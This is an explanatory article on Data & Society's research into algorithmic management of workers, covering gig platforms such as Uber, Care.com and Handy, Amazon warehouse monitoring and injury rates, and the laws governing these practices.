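# Data &amp; Society's research on labor, automation and algorithmic management

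## The research program and its definition of algorithmic management

Data & Society is a research institute in New York that studies the social effects of data-centric technology. Its program on work, Labor Futures, developed during the 2010s, and in February 2019 the institute's website listed it as Social Instabilities in Labor Futures. Much of its output concerns algorithmic management, meaning the use of software and worker data to assign, pace or evaluate work or to discipline workers, with automated systems making some or all of the decisions.

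In the 2010s, gig economy companies such as Uber and Lyft, whose apps match drivers with passengers, promised workers that they could be their own bosses. Alexandra Mateescu, an anthropologist by training and a founding member of the program, recalls in the Siegel Family Endowment's *Alexandra Mateescu on Workers' Experience of Technology, Worker Power, and Finding Hope* (2026) that contesting this story was a major reason for setting up the program. In its statement of purpose on the *Labor Futures* page, Data & Society more broadly criticizes talk of "the future of work" that treats new technology as inevitable and workers as its passive recipients. The program openly wants workers to have more say over the technology they work with, which is relevant when weighing its findings.

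Aiha Nguyen, who leads the program, wrote *The Constant Boss* (2021) on workplace surveillance. Alex Rosenblat studied Uber and its drivers, including in a 2016 article with Luke Stark on how much more the company knows than the drivers do. Julia Ticona and Mateescu studied care and domestic work, where many gig workers are women and where research on ride-hail drivers offered little insight.

Data & Society's publications rely on different kinds of evidence. A report such as *Beyond Disruption* (2018) draws on the experiences of ride-hail, care and cleaning workers. Such accounts can show that a practice exists and how it affects the people subject to it, but not how many people it affects. Explainers and primers, such as the 2024 primer on generative AI and Mateescu's *Challenging Worker Datafication* (2023), mostly organize existing findings. They can clarify a concept or draw attention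 to a pattern, but their factual claims are only as strong as the studies and journalism they rely on.

### The 2019 explainer

The program's main statement of the concept of algorithmic management is the explainer *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Mateescu and Nguyen, 2019). The explainer applies the term to varied tools and techniques that companies use to "remotely manage workforces". These tools rely on data collection and surveillance, which make "automated or semi-automated decision-making" possible.

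The term itself is older. Min Kyung Lee, Daniel Kusbit, Evan Metsky and Laura Dabbish (2015), in *Working with Machines*, coined it in a qualitative study of how Uber and Lyft drivers responded when algorithms assigned their work and evaluated their performance. Their definition concerned software that assumes managerial functions, together with the institutional arrangements that support it. Mateescu and Nguyen loosened this. On their wording the software need not take over a function completely, and the workplace need not be a platform. (The institute's web summary of the explainer omits "semi-automated", which makes the concept sound stricter than it is.)

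In *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* the two authors list five features that such systems typically have:

- extensive collection of data on workers, and surveillance of them through technology
- real-time response to that data
- automated or semi-automated decisions
- evaluation through ratings or other metrics
- "nudges" and penalties that influence behavior indirectly

Shift scheduling in shops shows how the features fit together. Wood (2021), in *Algorithmic Management*, a review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes Percolata, a system that around 40 retailers, including Uniqlo and 7-Eleven, reportedly used. Sensors in the shop track the flow of customers. The system combines these live counts with weather forecasts, online traffic, public holidays, promotions, past sales and each worker's sales to predict demand. It aims to schedule the mix of staff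 that will sell the most in every 15-minute slot. To do this, it ranks workers by sales productivity and profiles the hours and team combinations in which they sell best.

The software can turn these calculations into a finished schedule, but store managers often prefer to draw one up by hand from the demand forecast. In a 2020 policy paper for Acas, the British public body that advises on employment relations, Patrick Briône reports that some managers avoid the automatic function because it would end their personal control over who gets which shift. He also reports that scheduling systems typically give more shifts to the workers with the highest calculated performance. A worker with weak sales can therefore lose paid hours without being reprimanded.

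The worker receives only a schedule on a phone. A sales assistant with fewer hours next week cannot tell from it whether they were cut because of the weather, the ranking or the manager.

Scheduling software can also help workers. McDonald, Laundon and Williams (2024) mention clearer notice of available work and easier shift changes, but also shorter shifts and schedules that respond to neither workers' nor managers' needs. Wood cites a study by Van Oort of two US retailers, where a system called Kronos appeared to increase short shifts and fluctuating hours. When Forever 21 and Century 21 began using Kronos, hundreds of full-time workers reportedly learned that they would become part-time and lose their health benefits. This is hard to attribute to the software alone, because an employer has to accept part-time staffing as a goal before a program can schedule for it.

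Mateescu and Nguyen write that a company can use an algorithmic system to distance itself from the effects of its own business decisions, a problem they call accountability. They are also concerned that surveillance can speed up work and remove personal discretion, that workers cannot easily challenge a system they cannot see into, and that customer ratings can bring customers' prejudices into decisions about staff. The explainer also discusses employment status, since gig companies classify workers as independent contractors while using technology to control them.

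It covers cases beyond the gig economy only briefly. In delivery, companies including UPS, Amazon and grocery chains use automated systems to plan drivers' daily routes. In retail and services, automated scheduling replaces managers' discretion, and customer ratings replace some of their evaluation of workers. In hotels, software tracks housekeepers and directs them from room to room.

Outside the explainer, the hotel case is the best documented. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) described a 23-floor Marriott whose housekeepers took their assignments from an app called HotSOS. Speed matters commercially because a guest may walk in at any moment, and the time it takes to turn over a room can decide whether the hotel gets the booking. CleanLink reported that Ticona pointed to "hidden off-loaded costs": housekeepers lost the freedom to organize their day once managers could reassign rooms on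 the fly.

Proof News' *More Stress, Fewer Breaks* gives a later account of the same app, which ranks rooms using checkouts, requests for early check-in and guests' VIP status. A Las Vegas housekeeper, Elsa Roldan, described zigzagging between floors with a heavy cart and sometimes losing 20 minutes to travel. Another housekeeper found the app useful. The vendor, Amadeus, claims double-digit gains in productivity. A handful of interviews and a promotional video are not enough to show which experience is typical. The union in Las Vegas took the complaint about routes to the large casino hotels and won agreements in late 2022. Under these agreements, the software mostly keeps housekeepers near their stations, and they choose the order of their assigned rooms.

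### How much of the management is automated

If a shop manager still writes the schedule, it is fair to ask what is algorithmic about the management. Wood tackled this by adapting a scale that engineers use for self-driving vehicles. The lowest level is assistance, where managers must continuously use their own judgment. Partial automation runs unless a manager chooses to step in. Wood reserves the term algorithmic management for systems that direct, evaluate and discipline workers all at once, and divides these by how much they need people:

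| Level | Role of the human manager | Wood's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Must respond when the system asks for intervention | Amazon and similar logistics firms |
| High | Can overrule the system, which otherwise runs without help | Uber, UberEATS, Deliveroo, Foodora |
| Full | Cannot intervene at all | None |

On this scale, a manager who reads a Percolata forecast and then schedules by hand uses the software only as an aid. Even near the top of the scale, people are still involved. Deliveroo and Foodora employed dispatchers who watched riders and orders in real time and dealt with problems.

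Wood returned to the subject in *Algorithmic Management: From Technology to Politics and Theory* (2024), using survey data from the Joint Research Centre's *The rise of digital monitoring and algorithmic management of work* (2023). Interviewers visited 4,000 people in Spain and 3,000 in Germany between September 2021 and March 2022. Scheduling was the most common form of algorithmic management in both countries. Almost 20% of Spanish workers and more than 10% of German workers had their shifts or working time allocated automatically, while 7% and 3% had the speed of their work set automatically. Wood argues that scheduling tools tend to depend on a manager's input.

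These figures support the first half of Wood's claim but do not test the second, because the respondents were workers, who may well not know whether a supervisor changed a schedule before they received it. The question also seems to have covered tools that only communicate a schedule, so some respondents may have been describing a manager's own plan sent through an app, which would strengthen Wood's objection.

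Mateescu and Nguyen's definition of algorithmic management includes semi-automated decisions, so it covers a manager who signs off on a computed ranking. A stronger reason to count such cases is that having a human in the process may change little for the worker. Briken and Taylor, in a study of Amazon in the UK that Wood quotes, concluded that management there "consists of executing decisions based on data analytics". The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) likewise found that most current applications assist managers but often intensify work despite human oversight.

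The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives employers a reason to keep a person involved, because it restricts decisions that significantly affect people if they rest solely on automated processing. Regulators expect human review to have real influence on the decision. A definition of algorithmic management limited to full automation would miss most of the workplaces in dispute. But a broad definition covers both a sales forecast that a manager is free to ignore and an app that locks a driver out of work, and evidence that such apps cause harm doesn't show that such forecasts do.

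Wood's 2024 review also makes an arguably more damaging criticism, that researchers have concentrated on platforms and warehouses, generalized from single cases, and paid more attention to what the technology can do than to the bargaining that determines its use. Wood cites a study by Krzywdzinski and colleagues, which found that wearable devices brought standardized tasks and staff cuts in labor-intensive workplaces where employees had little bargaining power, while standardization reduced the intensity of work where they had strong bargaining power. The Las Vegas hotels fit this pattern, since the same app worked differently after a union contract. None of the explainer's five features would have predicted the difference.

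### Uptake and prevalence

Others have nonetheless used the definition. Briône's paper for Acas, which is independent work and not official Acas guidance, reproduces it with all five features. Briône also recommended that a human manager always have final responsibility for workplace decisions. The legal scholar Jeremias Adams-Prassl chose the explainer for the resources offered by Britain's Institute for the Future of Work. Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, also uses the phrase "automated or semi-automated decision-making" in *Platform work* (2025) without crediting anyone, so the phrase may have been in general use by then.

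When the explainer appeared, nobody knew how widespread these systems were, and as late as 2021 Wood knew of no large representative study. Several now exist, and their results differ widely. The highest figures come from the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, which summarizes a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers that the organization published in 2025. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firms had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average across France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and the figure for Japan was 40%. But a firm needed only one of 15 listed tools to count, and the definition includes collecting worker data without processing it, so a firm that only logs working hours electronically could qualify. The OECD attributes the high rates to its broad definition.

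Surveys of workers yield much lower numbers. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) covers all 27 member states, with 70,316 respondents according to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*. Algorithmic systems allocated work schedules for 24% of EU workers and tasks for 21%. Yet in the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, presented in Eurofound's *A new world of work*, only 10% said that a computer program determined, to a large or some extent, when they had to work, and 16% said one allocated their tasks. The second survey's stricter wording may explain part of the gap, since a worker whose manager adjusts an automatic schedule could reasonably answer yes to the first survey and no to the second.

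Monitoring is more common than either. In the Joint Research Centre survey, 37% of EU workers had their hours tracked automatically. This suggests that employers collect much data that does not yet feed into automated decisions, or at least not into decisions that workers recognize as automated.

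## How gig platforms match, rank and penalize workers

Gig workers find paid work one job at a time, usually through an app or website. In the United States, they are typically classified as contractors, so they lack most employment protections, such as a minimum wage. Much of Data & Society's research on the gig economy examines how independent these workers are in practice.

### Uber and its drivers

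In *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, Rosenblat and Stark (2016) studied Uber drivers from December 2014 to September 2015. They gathered about 1,350 items, mostly from five online forums for drivers, and interviewed seven drivers at length. Uber was then advertising "total control" to drivers, and 85% of drivers in a survey it commissioned in 2015 agreed that flexibility was a major reason for driving.

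Drivers chose their own hours, but their earnings depended on prices and incentives that Uber could change at any time. One of these was surge pricing, which raises fares where passengers outnumber available drivers. The app showed surging areas on a map, but the rate depended on the passenger's location. A driver who entered an area marked at 3.5 times the normal fare could receive a request from a neighboring area at 1.5 times. Sometimes so many drivers converged on an area that the surge disappeared before they found a passenger.

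Uber also sent drivers forecasts of high demand, in much the same language it used for demand it had measured. When one driver complained of a dead night after such a forecast, a support representative replied that Uber based its predictions on previous years and that they would never be completely accurate.

Uber offered some drivers a guaranteed hourly rate. To qualify, they typically had to accept 90% of requests and, in each hour, complete a trip and stay online for at least 50 minutes. Rosenblat and Stark compare this to shift work, though Uber presented it as optional.

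Passengers did much of the supervising by rating drivers from one to five stars. A driver generally needed an average of about 4.6 over the last 500 rated trips to stay on the app, so a passenger who meant four stars as a compliment was in effect giving a failing grade. The app offered no separate way to rate Uber itself, so drivers could also lose stars over a high fare.

Rosenblat and Stark argue mainly that Uber could control drivers without giving them orders because it knew so much more than they did, which they call information asymmetry. Disputes over pay illustrate this. Larry, who drove near Austin, Texas, lost about half of one fare after a passenger complained of an inefficient route. Uber logged drivers' routes, but Larry got the money back only by sending dashboard-camera footage of the passenger telling him where to turn.

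The study acknowledges that drivers who post in forums may be more opinionated than others, or may have gone there because something went wrong. This weakness matters less for evidence about how the app worked, since any driver using it could face the same rules.

### Three jobs on three kinds of platform

In *Beyond Disruption* (2018), Ticona, Mateescu and Rosenblat asked how well Uber represents gig work in general. In 2017 they conducted more than 100 semi-structured interviews with ride-hail drivers, housecleaners, and people who care for children or the elderly in private homes. Most of the interviewees worked in New York, Atlanta or Washington, DC. The researchers also observed online groups where these workers discussed their jobs.

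They distinguish two main types of platform. An on-demand platform itself matches a worker to a client and sets the terms of the job. A marketplace platform ranks and displays workers, and clients choose among them. In slides for a webinar by an American anti-poverty organization, CLASP's *Technology and the Changing Nature of Low-Wage Work* (2018), Ticona and Mateescu set out which parts of a job each type controls, along with a hybrid of the two:

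| Type | What the platform handles | Source of revenue | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand | Matching, hiring, dispatch, the task and payment | Fees | Uber, Lyft, Instacart |
| Marketplace | Matching and hiring | Subscriptions, with a free basic service | Care.com, SitterCity, UrbanSitter |
| Hybrid | Matching, hiring, dispatch and payment, with worker profiles and limited choice | Fees | Handy, TaskRabbit |

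In the version of Uber's app that Rosenblat and Stark studied, drivers had about 15 seconds to accept a request, without seeing the destination or fare. Uber expected them to accept most requests, such as 80% or 90%, and drivers who cancelled unprofitable trips risked deactivation, meaning suspension or permanent removal from the app. A driver from Raleigh, North Carolina, said he might travel 15 minutes to take someone half a mile.

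The minimum fare in Savannah, Georgia, was $5. Uber took a $1 fee and then at least 20% of the remaining $4, so the driver got at most $3.20 before paying for fuel and the other costs of running the car. Uber had a reasonable argument for hiding destinations, since drivers who can see them may refuse to serve some neighborhoods, but that argument doesn't explain why the driver should bear the loss on a bad trip.

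In their 2017 interviews, Ticona and colleagues again found that workers faced penalties for turning down jobs whose details they could not see. Drivers also made up for the app's mistakes. If it gave them incorrect information, they might report reaching the pick-up point while still a block away, so the passenger got a smooth ride and probably never learned of the problem.

Parents on Care.com look through a ranked list of nannies rather than having one dispatched to them, so a nanny first has to get noticed. Her profile may include photographs, videos, her work history, a personal statement, reviews and badges. Care sites also rank workers on responsiveness, which favors those with fast internet and time to watch their phones. They may highlight workers who sign up for mobile alerts or accept credit cards, neither of which is related to looking after children.

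The company decides which signals count. A family can read a great deal about a worker, who sees little about them before she applies. She also keeps up a profile and answers messages without pay. Skill as a carer does not help with these tasks, which are harder for people who did not grow up with the technology. An elder care companion whom the researchers call Gloria ran her mother's carer profile, uploading the picture and handling most of the first contact with clients.

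Handy, a hybrid platform, charged cleaners for cancelling jobs and deducted the fees from their future earnings. One cleaner, Takarah, was disputing a $15 fee from a job where the client accused her of being late and then cancelled. She also owed $40 for cancelling a job when her daughter was unwell. After both fees, a four-hour job paying $60 would leave her with $5.

Hybrid platforms also keep communication between worker and client inside the app and penalize transactions outside it. One cleaner could not return a client's key after a job because the client's address had disappeared from her app. The client complained, and the platform suspended her.

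Ticona told the story somewhat differently in NPR Illinois' *Move Over Uber* (2018). In that version, the cleaner forgot to leave the key in the agreed place, the client reported it stolen or missing, and the cleaner's suspension then prevented her from contacting the client. The two versions differ on who made the first mistake, but in both the platform had the client's details and the cleaner did not, so she could not fix the problem herself. It took her two months to get her account back.

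### Ratings, safety and discrimination

Workers on Care.com could not rate the clients who rated them. Ticona pointed out to NPR Illinois that a successful nanny may work regularly for only a few families and so has few reviews to average out a bad one. After a single one-star review, a nanny with four five-star reviews would drop from 5.0 to 4.2, while a driver with 499 five-star trips would drop only to 4.99.

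Ratings gave workers a reason to put up with treatment they would rather refuse. The Nation's *What Happens When Care Work Comes on Demand?* quotes from the report's interview with Dora, a young Black housecleaner, about a client who watched her the whole time she worked. She wanted to leave but hesitated, because clients who made her uncomfortable had retaliated with low ratings before, and ratings affected both how many jobs she got and what they paid.

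Before a job, some workers looked up the client or gave friends and family the details in case they did not come back. Ticona and colleagues found that women of color could face greater risks from knowing so little about a client. Care workers of color also felt more pressure to manage how they appeared online, because they expected clients to stereotype them. The report relates this to the history of domestic work in the United States, where women of color and immigrants have long done much of the paid work in other people's homes.

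Immigration status also affected pay. Ticona told The Nation that Care.com encouraged on-the-books employment but didn't enforce it. Undocumented workers and the very poor had reasons to take cash and maximize their immediate income, even though off-the-books work leaves no official record of employment.

Care workers also face fraud. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Child Care Gig Workers Are Getting Scammed*, Ticona and Mateescu interviewed more than 40 in-home care workers, over 60% of whom had come across a scam involving checks that bounce. Some said they had nearly turned down the interview because they thought the study was a scam, so the most cautious workers may well be missing from such research.

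Still, many interviewees wanted the platform involved. Some drivers felt safer going into neighborhoods they considered risky because the company had a record of the passenger. Many cleaners preferred to keep messages in the app because the messages gave them some evidence if a client complained. Rob, who worked through TaskRabbit, used the chat as a transcript and invoice, and recommended keeping before-and-after photographs. Platform records expose workers to penalties, but they also protect workers, at least when workers can access them.

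Workers used online groups to swap advice and compare screenshots, which sometimes exposed unfair practices. The groups were much less useful for organizing. Nannies mostly work for different families, and Ticona told The Nation that people doing similar work did not necessarily see themselves as sharing an identity. Workers came closest to organizing when they were angry at the platforms themselves, for example over unfair suspensions.

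*Platform Counterpublics* (Ticona and Tsapatsaris, 2023) later examined gossip among workers as a form of resistance in its own right. Even if gossip counts as resistance, swapping stories falls short of being able to bargain.

### Caste and race outside the United States

In *The Formalization of Social Precarities*, the institute's anthology on India, Brazil and Bangladesh, Tandon, Rathi and colleagues (2024) argue that platforms build existing social hierarchies into their rules and data.

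The Indian chapter is about gated apartment complexes in New Delhi. Many use an app called MyGate, which claimed more than 25,000 complexes across India. Guards use it to register visitors and sort workers into occupations. Residents can review their domestic workers and see when those workers are in other households. The app can alert guards if a delivery worker stays inside too long. Some buildings also ban couriers from the residents' elevators. The delivery platform keeps timing couriers while the building's restrictions slow them down. Ashrit, a courier, said he minded the identity checks less than the wait when customers forgot to approve his entry.

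MyGate's business overlaps with that of companies that direct gig workers, though it does not employ the couriers. Urban Company, an Indian platform for beauty and home services, invested 500 million rupees (about $6.1 million) in MyGate. Preeti, a beauty worker with Urban Company, carried a bag weighing more than seven kilograms between appointments. She said asking a customer to fill her water bottle could get her a poor rating.

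Tandon and Rathi visited four complexes in 2023 and spoke with six guards, seven workers and three members of residents' associations. Because caste is a sensitive subject, they did not ask about it directly but interpreted what people told them in light of earlier research. The chapter therefore gives much stronger evidence of what the app does than of how far caste explains it. Separate entrances and suspicion of domestic workers existed before MyGate, as Tandon and Rathi emphasize.

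In Brazil, Ludmila Costhek Abílio had interviewed and surveyed motorcycle couriers since 2012, before delivery apps took over the trade, so her research allows a comparison of the work before and after the apps, which the Delhi study does not. Afrânio, a Black courier who began in the 1980s, remembered when the company owned the motorcycle and paid for fuel and maintenance. Outsourcing had already moved such costs onto workers before the apps arrived. App couriers also pay for their smartphones and delivery bags. Bicycle couriers, a newer group, are mostly young and Black. When a gated building delays one of them and the food arrives cold, he can lose pay or his account because of the customer's bad review.

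The Bangladeshi chapter follows women who do domestic work. It argues that platforms could have set basic standards and defined what a job includes, but chose not to.

Organizing went further in India than it had in the American groups. During protests against Urban Company in 2022, a gig workers' union included access to toilets and drinking water among its 12 demands. As a concession, the company promised to send customers messages encouraging them to offer both, which left the decision to the customer.

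### How far the findings apply

The interviews show how a missing address can lead to a suspension, but not how many cleaners get suspended or what the average driver earns after expenses. The companies have records that could provide these figures, but Abílio notes that Brazilian delivery platforms do not even disclose how many couriers they have, or their hours and pay.

In a survey reported in *Surveilled and Directed*, Swaner (2026) found that more than one in five New Yorkers do gig work and that concern about how apps direct it is widespread among them. The survey shows the reach of the problem better than interviews can, though workers who are worried have not necessarily been penalized by a platform.

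Several smaller studies suggest that the basic distinction between platforms also applies elsewhere. *On-Demand and Marketplace Platforms* applies it to 20 women doing personal care work in Ontario. Rodríguez-Modroño and Medina Calvo (2026), in *Regimes of socio-technical control in Spanish care platform work*, mapped 34 platforms and interviewed 22 workers. They describe companies that selectively reveal information to steer workers' decisions, much as Uber did.

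But the effects vary. In *Trusted Strangers*, Ticona and Mateescu (2018) argue that care platforms try to formalize employment by making workers more visible, whereas people usually associate Uber with making work more informal. In *Regional Diversity in Autonomy and Work*, Rosenblat and Hwang (2016) treat drivers' autonomy as varying by region even within ride-hailing.

*The contingencies of platform power and risk management in the gig economy* (2024) considers gig work in the context of the rest of a person's life. A platform can help someone manage risk or add to it, depending on how it treats workers and on what other support and obligations they have. Someone with a salary and a few free evenings can ignore a bad request, but a driver with rent due may not be able to, even though the app treats them the same way.

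Rosenblat and Stark had already suggested that control through the app may matter more to drivers who rely on it for their main income, and that a minority of drivers may do most of the driving. If so, a survey that counts every driver equally could understate how much driving people do under pressure.

Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that workers of color in the United States tend to depend more on the apps. Gebrial, who interviewed more than 100 London workers on Uber and the childcare app Bubble, treats race and migration as central to how such platforms operate. This supports the institute's emphasis on inequality, but it also means that a single account of "the gig worker" will describe some workers poorly.

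### Employee or contractor

The legal argument is mostly about whether a company that controls workers in these ways should count as their employer. Uber argued in court that it made its money by licensing software. At the 2018 CLASP webinar, Ceilidh Gao of the National Employment Law Project, an American workers' rights group, listed nine states where legislators had introduced bills that year to deny employee status to workers on a "marketplace platform". Ticona and colleagues use that term differently.

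Human Rights Watch has since examined seven companies in the United States, including Uber, DoorDash and Amazon Flex, and found that all set pay unilaterally. Workers' access to good jobs often depended on their ratings and on how many offers they accepted, so the main features of the system Rosenblat and Stark described have lasted.

The European Union adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024 and gave member states until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law. When the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, national law must presume that the person is an employee, though the platform can try to prove otherwise.

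The directive's main rules on automated decisions also protect people who are genuinely self-employed. Platforms must tell workers what their systems monitor and which factors influence decisions. They may not process data about workers' emotional states or private conversations. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give its reasons in writing. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. Under these rules, the cleaner who lost her account for two months over a key would have had an explanation and a deadline for the platform's reply, though the platform could still have rejected her side of the story.

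It is less clear how much the directive will help nannies. It covers platforms that organize work, and its preamble excludes sites that only advertise services or display the people offering them. A site that ranks workers arguably does more than that. But a nanny who falls to the bottom of the list still has her account, so the rules on suspension may not help her even if the site is covered.

The United States has no national equivalent, and a worker's status can depend on the state and the law at issue. In May 2025 Department of Labor investigators stopped applying a 2024 rule that had made it harder to classify workers as contractors. In California, app-based drivers remain contractors with some guaranteed pay and benefits under Proposition 22, which voters passed in 2020 and the state's Supreme Court upheld in 2024. Since January 2026 California has also allowed ride-hail drivers to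 unionize without becoming employees. Massachusetts voters approved a similar arrangement in 2024.

Protection against deactivation is just as uneven. *Fired by an App* (2023) describes Uber and Lyft drivers who lost their accounts suddenly and without explanation, and who had no access to the process for customer complaints against them. Washington State and Colorado now regulate when and how ride-hail drivers can be deactivated. Since January 2025, Seattle has required delivery apps and similar companies to give most workers 14 days' notice, show them the records behind the decision and let them challenge it. In much of the country, a worker who loses an account can appeal only to the company that closed it.

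## How workplace monitoring becomes pace, schedules and discipline

Companies also use software to monitor people with ordinary jobs in warehouses, shops and offices. These employees have protections that gig workers lack, but US law gives their employers broad freedom to collect data about them. Mateescu and Nguyen (2019), in *Workplace Monitoring & Surveillance*, identify four trends in how employers use that freedom:

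- tools that predict employees' behavior or flag suspected rule-breaking
- collection of biometric and health data, for example through fitness trackers and biometric time clocks
- remote monitoring and time-tracking
- algorithmic management and gamification, which turns work into a contest over performance metrics

Upwork, a site for hiring freelancers, can log keystrokes and mouse clicks and take screenshots to measure working time for clients. Group brainstorming and long-term planning produce little of this recorded activity, so a freelancer may not get paid for them. Detailed time records can also help an employer reduce what counts as paid time, according to a passage from the explainer quoted in *On Surveillance in the Workplace* (Schneier, 2019). Schneier, a security expert, adds that such technology generally reaches people with diminished rights first, including prisoners and soldiers.

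### From a scan to a warning

In *The Constant Boss*, Nguyen follows Rina, an Amazon warehouse worker, through a working day to show how data turns into decisions. Rina swipes an employee ID to get in, and sensors then track her around the building. She inspects 1,800 packages an hour, or one every two seconds, while scanners on the conveyor belt measure her pace. She has 30 minutes for lunch. Walking to and from a break room seven minutes away would take 14 of them, so she thinks carefully about where to leave her food.

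Amazon also measures Rina's time off task, meaning time when she is logged in but not registering work. Going to the bathroom outside a scheduled break adds to it. Wilneida Negrón and Nguyen explain in Stanford Social Innovation Review that a slow conveyor belt also adds to it, unless she asks for another task. She can therefore get into trouble for having nothing to do. She cannot see her time-off-task score, though she can lose her job over it.

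A US Senate inquiry later collected much more evidence on how Amazon enforces its pace. For *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), the majority staff of the Senate HELP Committee, under Senator Bernie Sanders, interviewed 135 current and former Amazon workers. They found that automated systems start disciplinary procedures against workers who cannot keep up, and that these can end in dismissal. One packer near St. Louis had a card that broke her job into timed steps. She had 37 seconds to assemble, fill, close and label a box, whether it held one item or 30.

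Rina's case is atypical in some respects. Her rate of 1,800 an hour is clearly not a general Amazon quota. The fastest expected rate that packers described to the Senate staff was 600 an hour, though packing is a different job from inspecting packages on a belt. Some workers could also see their own rate on a screen throughout the shift, while others learned days or weeks later that they had fallen behind. Amazon says employees in its fulfillment centers can see their performance at any time.

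### What workers lose

Nguyen describes four main harms. The first is speedups, which Rina's job illustrates. The pressure can continue even after a worker meets a target. One worker told the Senate HELP Committee that managers then "push you to beat your best number".

Monitoring can also make employment less secure, because it lets a company control people's work without employing them directly. Equitable Growth's *Workplace surveillance is becoming the new normal for U.S. workers* describes AI cameras that Amazon introduced in its delivery vans. The drivers work for smaller firms that Amazon calls delivery service partners. The cameras let Amazon watch how they drive, while those firms are responsible for their pay and conditions.

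The third harm is that employers shift costs and risks onto workers. For example, a shop that once paid its staff through a quiet afternoon can use scheduling software to cut their shifts, so they lose those wages.

Nguyen's fourth concern is racial profiling. Mateescu later cited a study of Amazon warehouses which found that managers frequently called the police to workplace disputes, particularly at sites where most employees were Black. Monitoring may make this worse by giving managers more incidents to act on, but the police calls alone do not show that it does, because managers can also call the police without any sensors.

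### Why consent means little

Privacy law often relies on people agreeing to the use of their data. Nguyen argues that this works badly in a workplace, where refusing may mean losing one's income. The van drivers had to sign a form consenting to the collection of their biometric data or lose their jobs. Walmart employees were asked to install an inventory app on their own phones. The app needed constant access to the camera and location, and it kept sharing information after work unless they remembered to turn it off.

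Even a real right to refuse would not solve the problem if an employer judges each worker against the others. In a 2019 post on the monitoring explainer, Nguyen described information asymmetries as collective. Amazon has since confirmed part of this mechanism, saying it bases its expectations on what the team at a site is achieving in a given week. It presents this as proof that the expectations are reasonable.

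When most of a team speeds up, perhaps out of fear of discipline, the standard rises for everyone. A worker who kept her own data private would still have to match a pace calculated from her colleagues' data. Amazon also lets workers see how they rank. One packer learned from a message during her shift that she was eighth out of 63.

### Customers as supervisors

While *The Constant Boss* is about monitoring by employers, Nguyen and Zelickson (2022) studied monitoring by customers in *At the Digital Doorstep*. They interviewed delivery drivers and video doorbell owners across the United States, focusing on Amazon's Ring cameras and its Flex drivers, independent contractors who deliver packages in their own cars.

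The two researchers use the term "boss behavior" for how customers treated delivery drivers. In an interview for Marketplace's *What the era of "doorbell surveillance" means for delivery drivers* (2022), Nguyen described a woman who checked her app three to five times a day when she expected a delivery, then watched the driver at work. Other customers gave drivers instructions, such as to leave the package in a car trunk. Some reported drivers to the retailer or the police, or posted the footage online to shame them.

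Drivers adapted to the cameras. Some waved at them without knowing whether anyone was home, and one apologized to the camera after knocking something over. Black drivers felt that, because of their race, neighbors watched them more than they watched other drivers.

Vice's *Ring Cameras Are Being Used to Control and Surveil Overworked Delivery Workers* quotes Nguyen and Zelickson's argument that supervision of Amazon's drivers, formerly "a labor cost", has become "a revenue stream" for the company, because customers buy its Ring cameras and then do the supervising. Their argument describes the economic result well, but it does not show that Amazon sells doorbells for that purpose. Most people presumably buy one to deter thieves or see who is at the door.

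Some drivers also liked the cameras. These drivers work alone on strangers' property, and one had met a homeowner carrying a gun. A recording could help them if a customer attacked them or accused them of theft. But the customer controls the recording, unlike the chat records on gig platforms.

### Does the pace injure people?

*The Constant Boss* is weak evidence for how common these harms are. Nguyen drew on dozens of conversations with workers, unions and privacy groups, but she doesn't specify a sample, and much of her account comes from one worker. Injuries are the easiest harm to check, because US employers have to report them.

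The Senate staff used figures that Amazon reports to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. The table shows recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers. A recordable injury is roughly one that needs more than first aid or keeps someone from their normal work.

| Year | Amazon's US warehouses | All US warehouses with at least 1,000 workers |
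|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

Amazon prefers to compare itself with large warehouses because its own large warehouses have 1,400 employees on average. But in 2023 it operated 168 of the 255 US warehouses of that size and employed nearly 80% of the people in them, so most of the comparison group was Amazon itself. The average for US warehouses of all sizes that year was 4.8. Senate staff removed Amazon from the industry figures and found that its rate was nearly double that of the remaining warehouses in each year from 2017 to 2023.

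Later data from the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labor unions, is consistent with this. Its *Failure To Deliver* (2025) reports that Amazon's serious injury rate in 2024 was nearly twice that of its peers. According to the center's *'Get back to work'*, Amazon had 39% of US warehouse workers that year and 56% of the serious injuries.

Amazon reports, however, that the recordable injury rate in its US warehouses fell by 16% in 2025 and by 39% over six years. Applying the 39% drop to the Senate staff's 2019 figure gives a rate of about 5.5, still above the industry's 2023 average. In 2021 Amazon promised to halve its injury rate by 2025, but it fell short even when measured from 2019, the worst year in the table.

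It also reports that the rate of injuries causing at least a day off work fell 79% over six years, though it was flat in 2025. This rate excludes people who move straight to lighter duties after an injury. The Senate staff suspect that Amazon's first-aid centers keep some injuries out of the official figures altogether. An Amazon spokesperson told Axios that there was "zero truth" to the claim of systemic under-reporting (*Amazon manipulates worker injury data, Senate panel's probe alleges*, 2024).

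A high injury rate does not prove that pace is the cause. The best evidence on that question comes from Project Soteria, an internal Amazon study that began in 2020. During the pandemic, Amazon had stopped disciplining workers for missing speed requirements and given them more time off. The Soteria team found that both changes lowered the risk of injury and asked to make them permanent. Senior leaders refused, citing concern about productivity and on-time delivery. The finding about discipline matters for Nguyen's argument because it suggests that disciplining workers for being slow contributes to their injuries.

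Amazon calls Soteria flawed and says its own economists rejected the analysis. It also points to a case in Washington State, where a judge heard six weeks of testimony and threw out safety citations against the company, ruling that the state had not established that the pace of work was hazardous. The ruling survived an appeal. It is a serious setback for the injury claim, but it doesn't prove that the work is safe.

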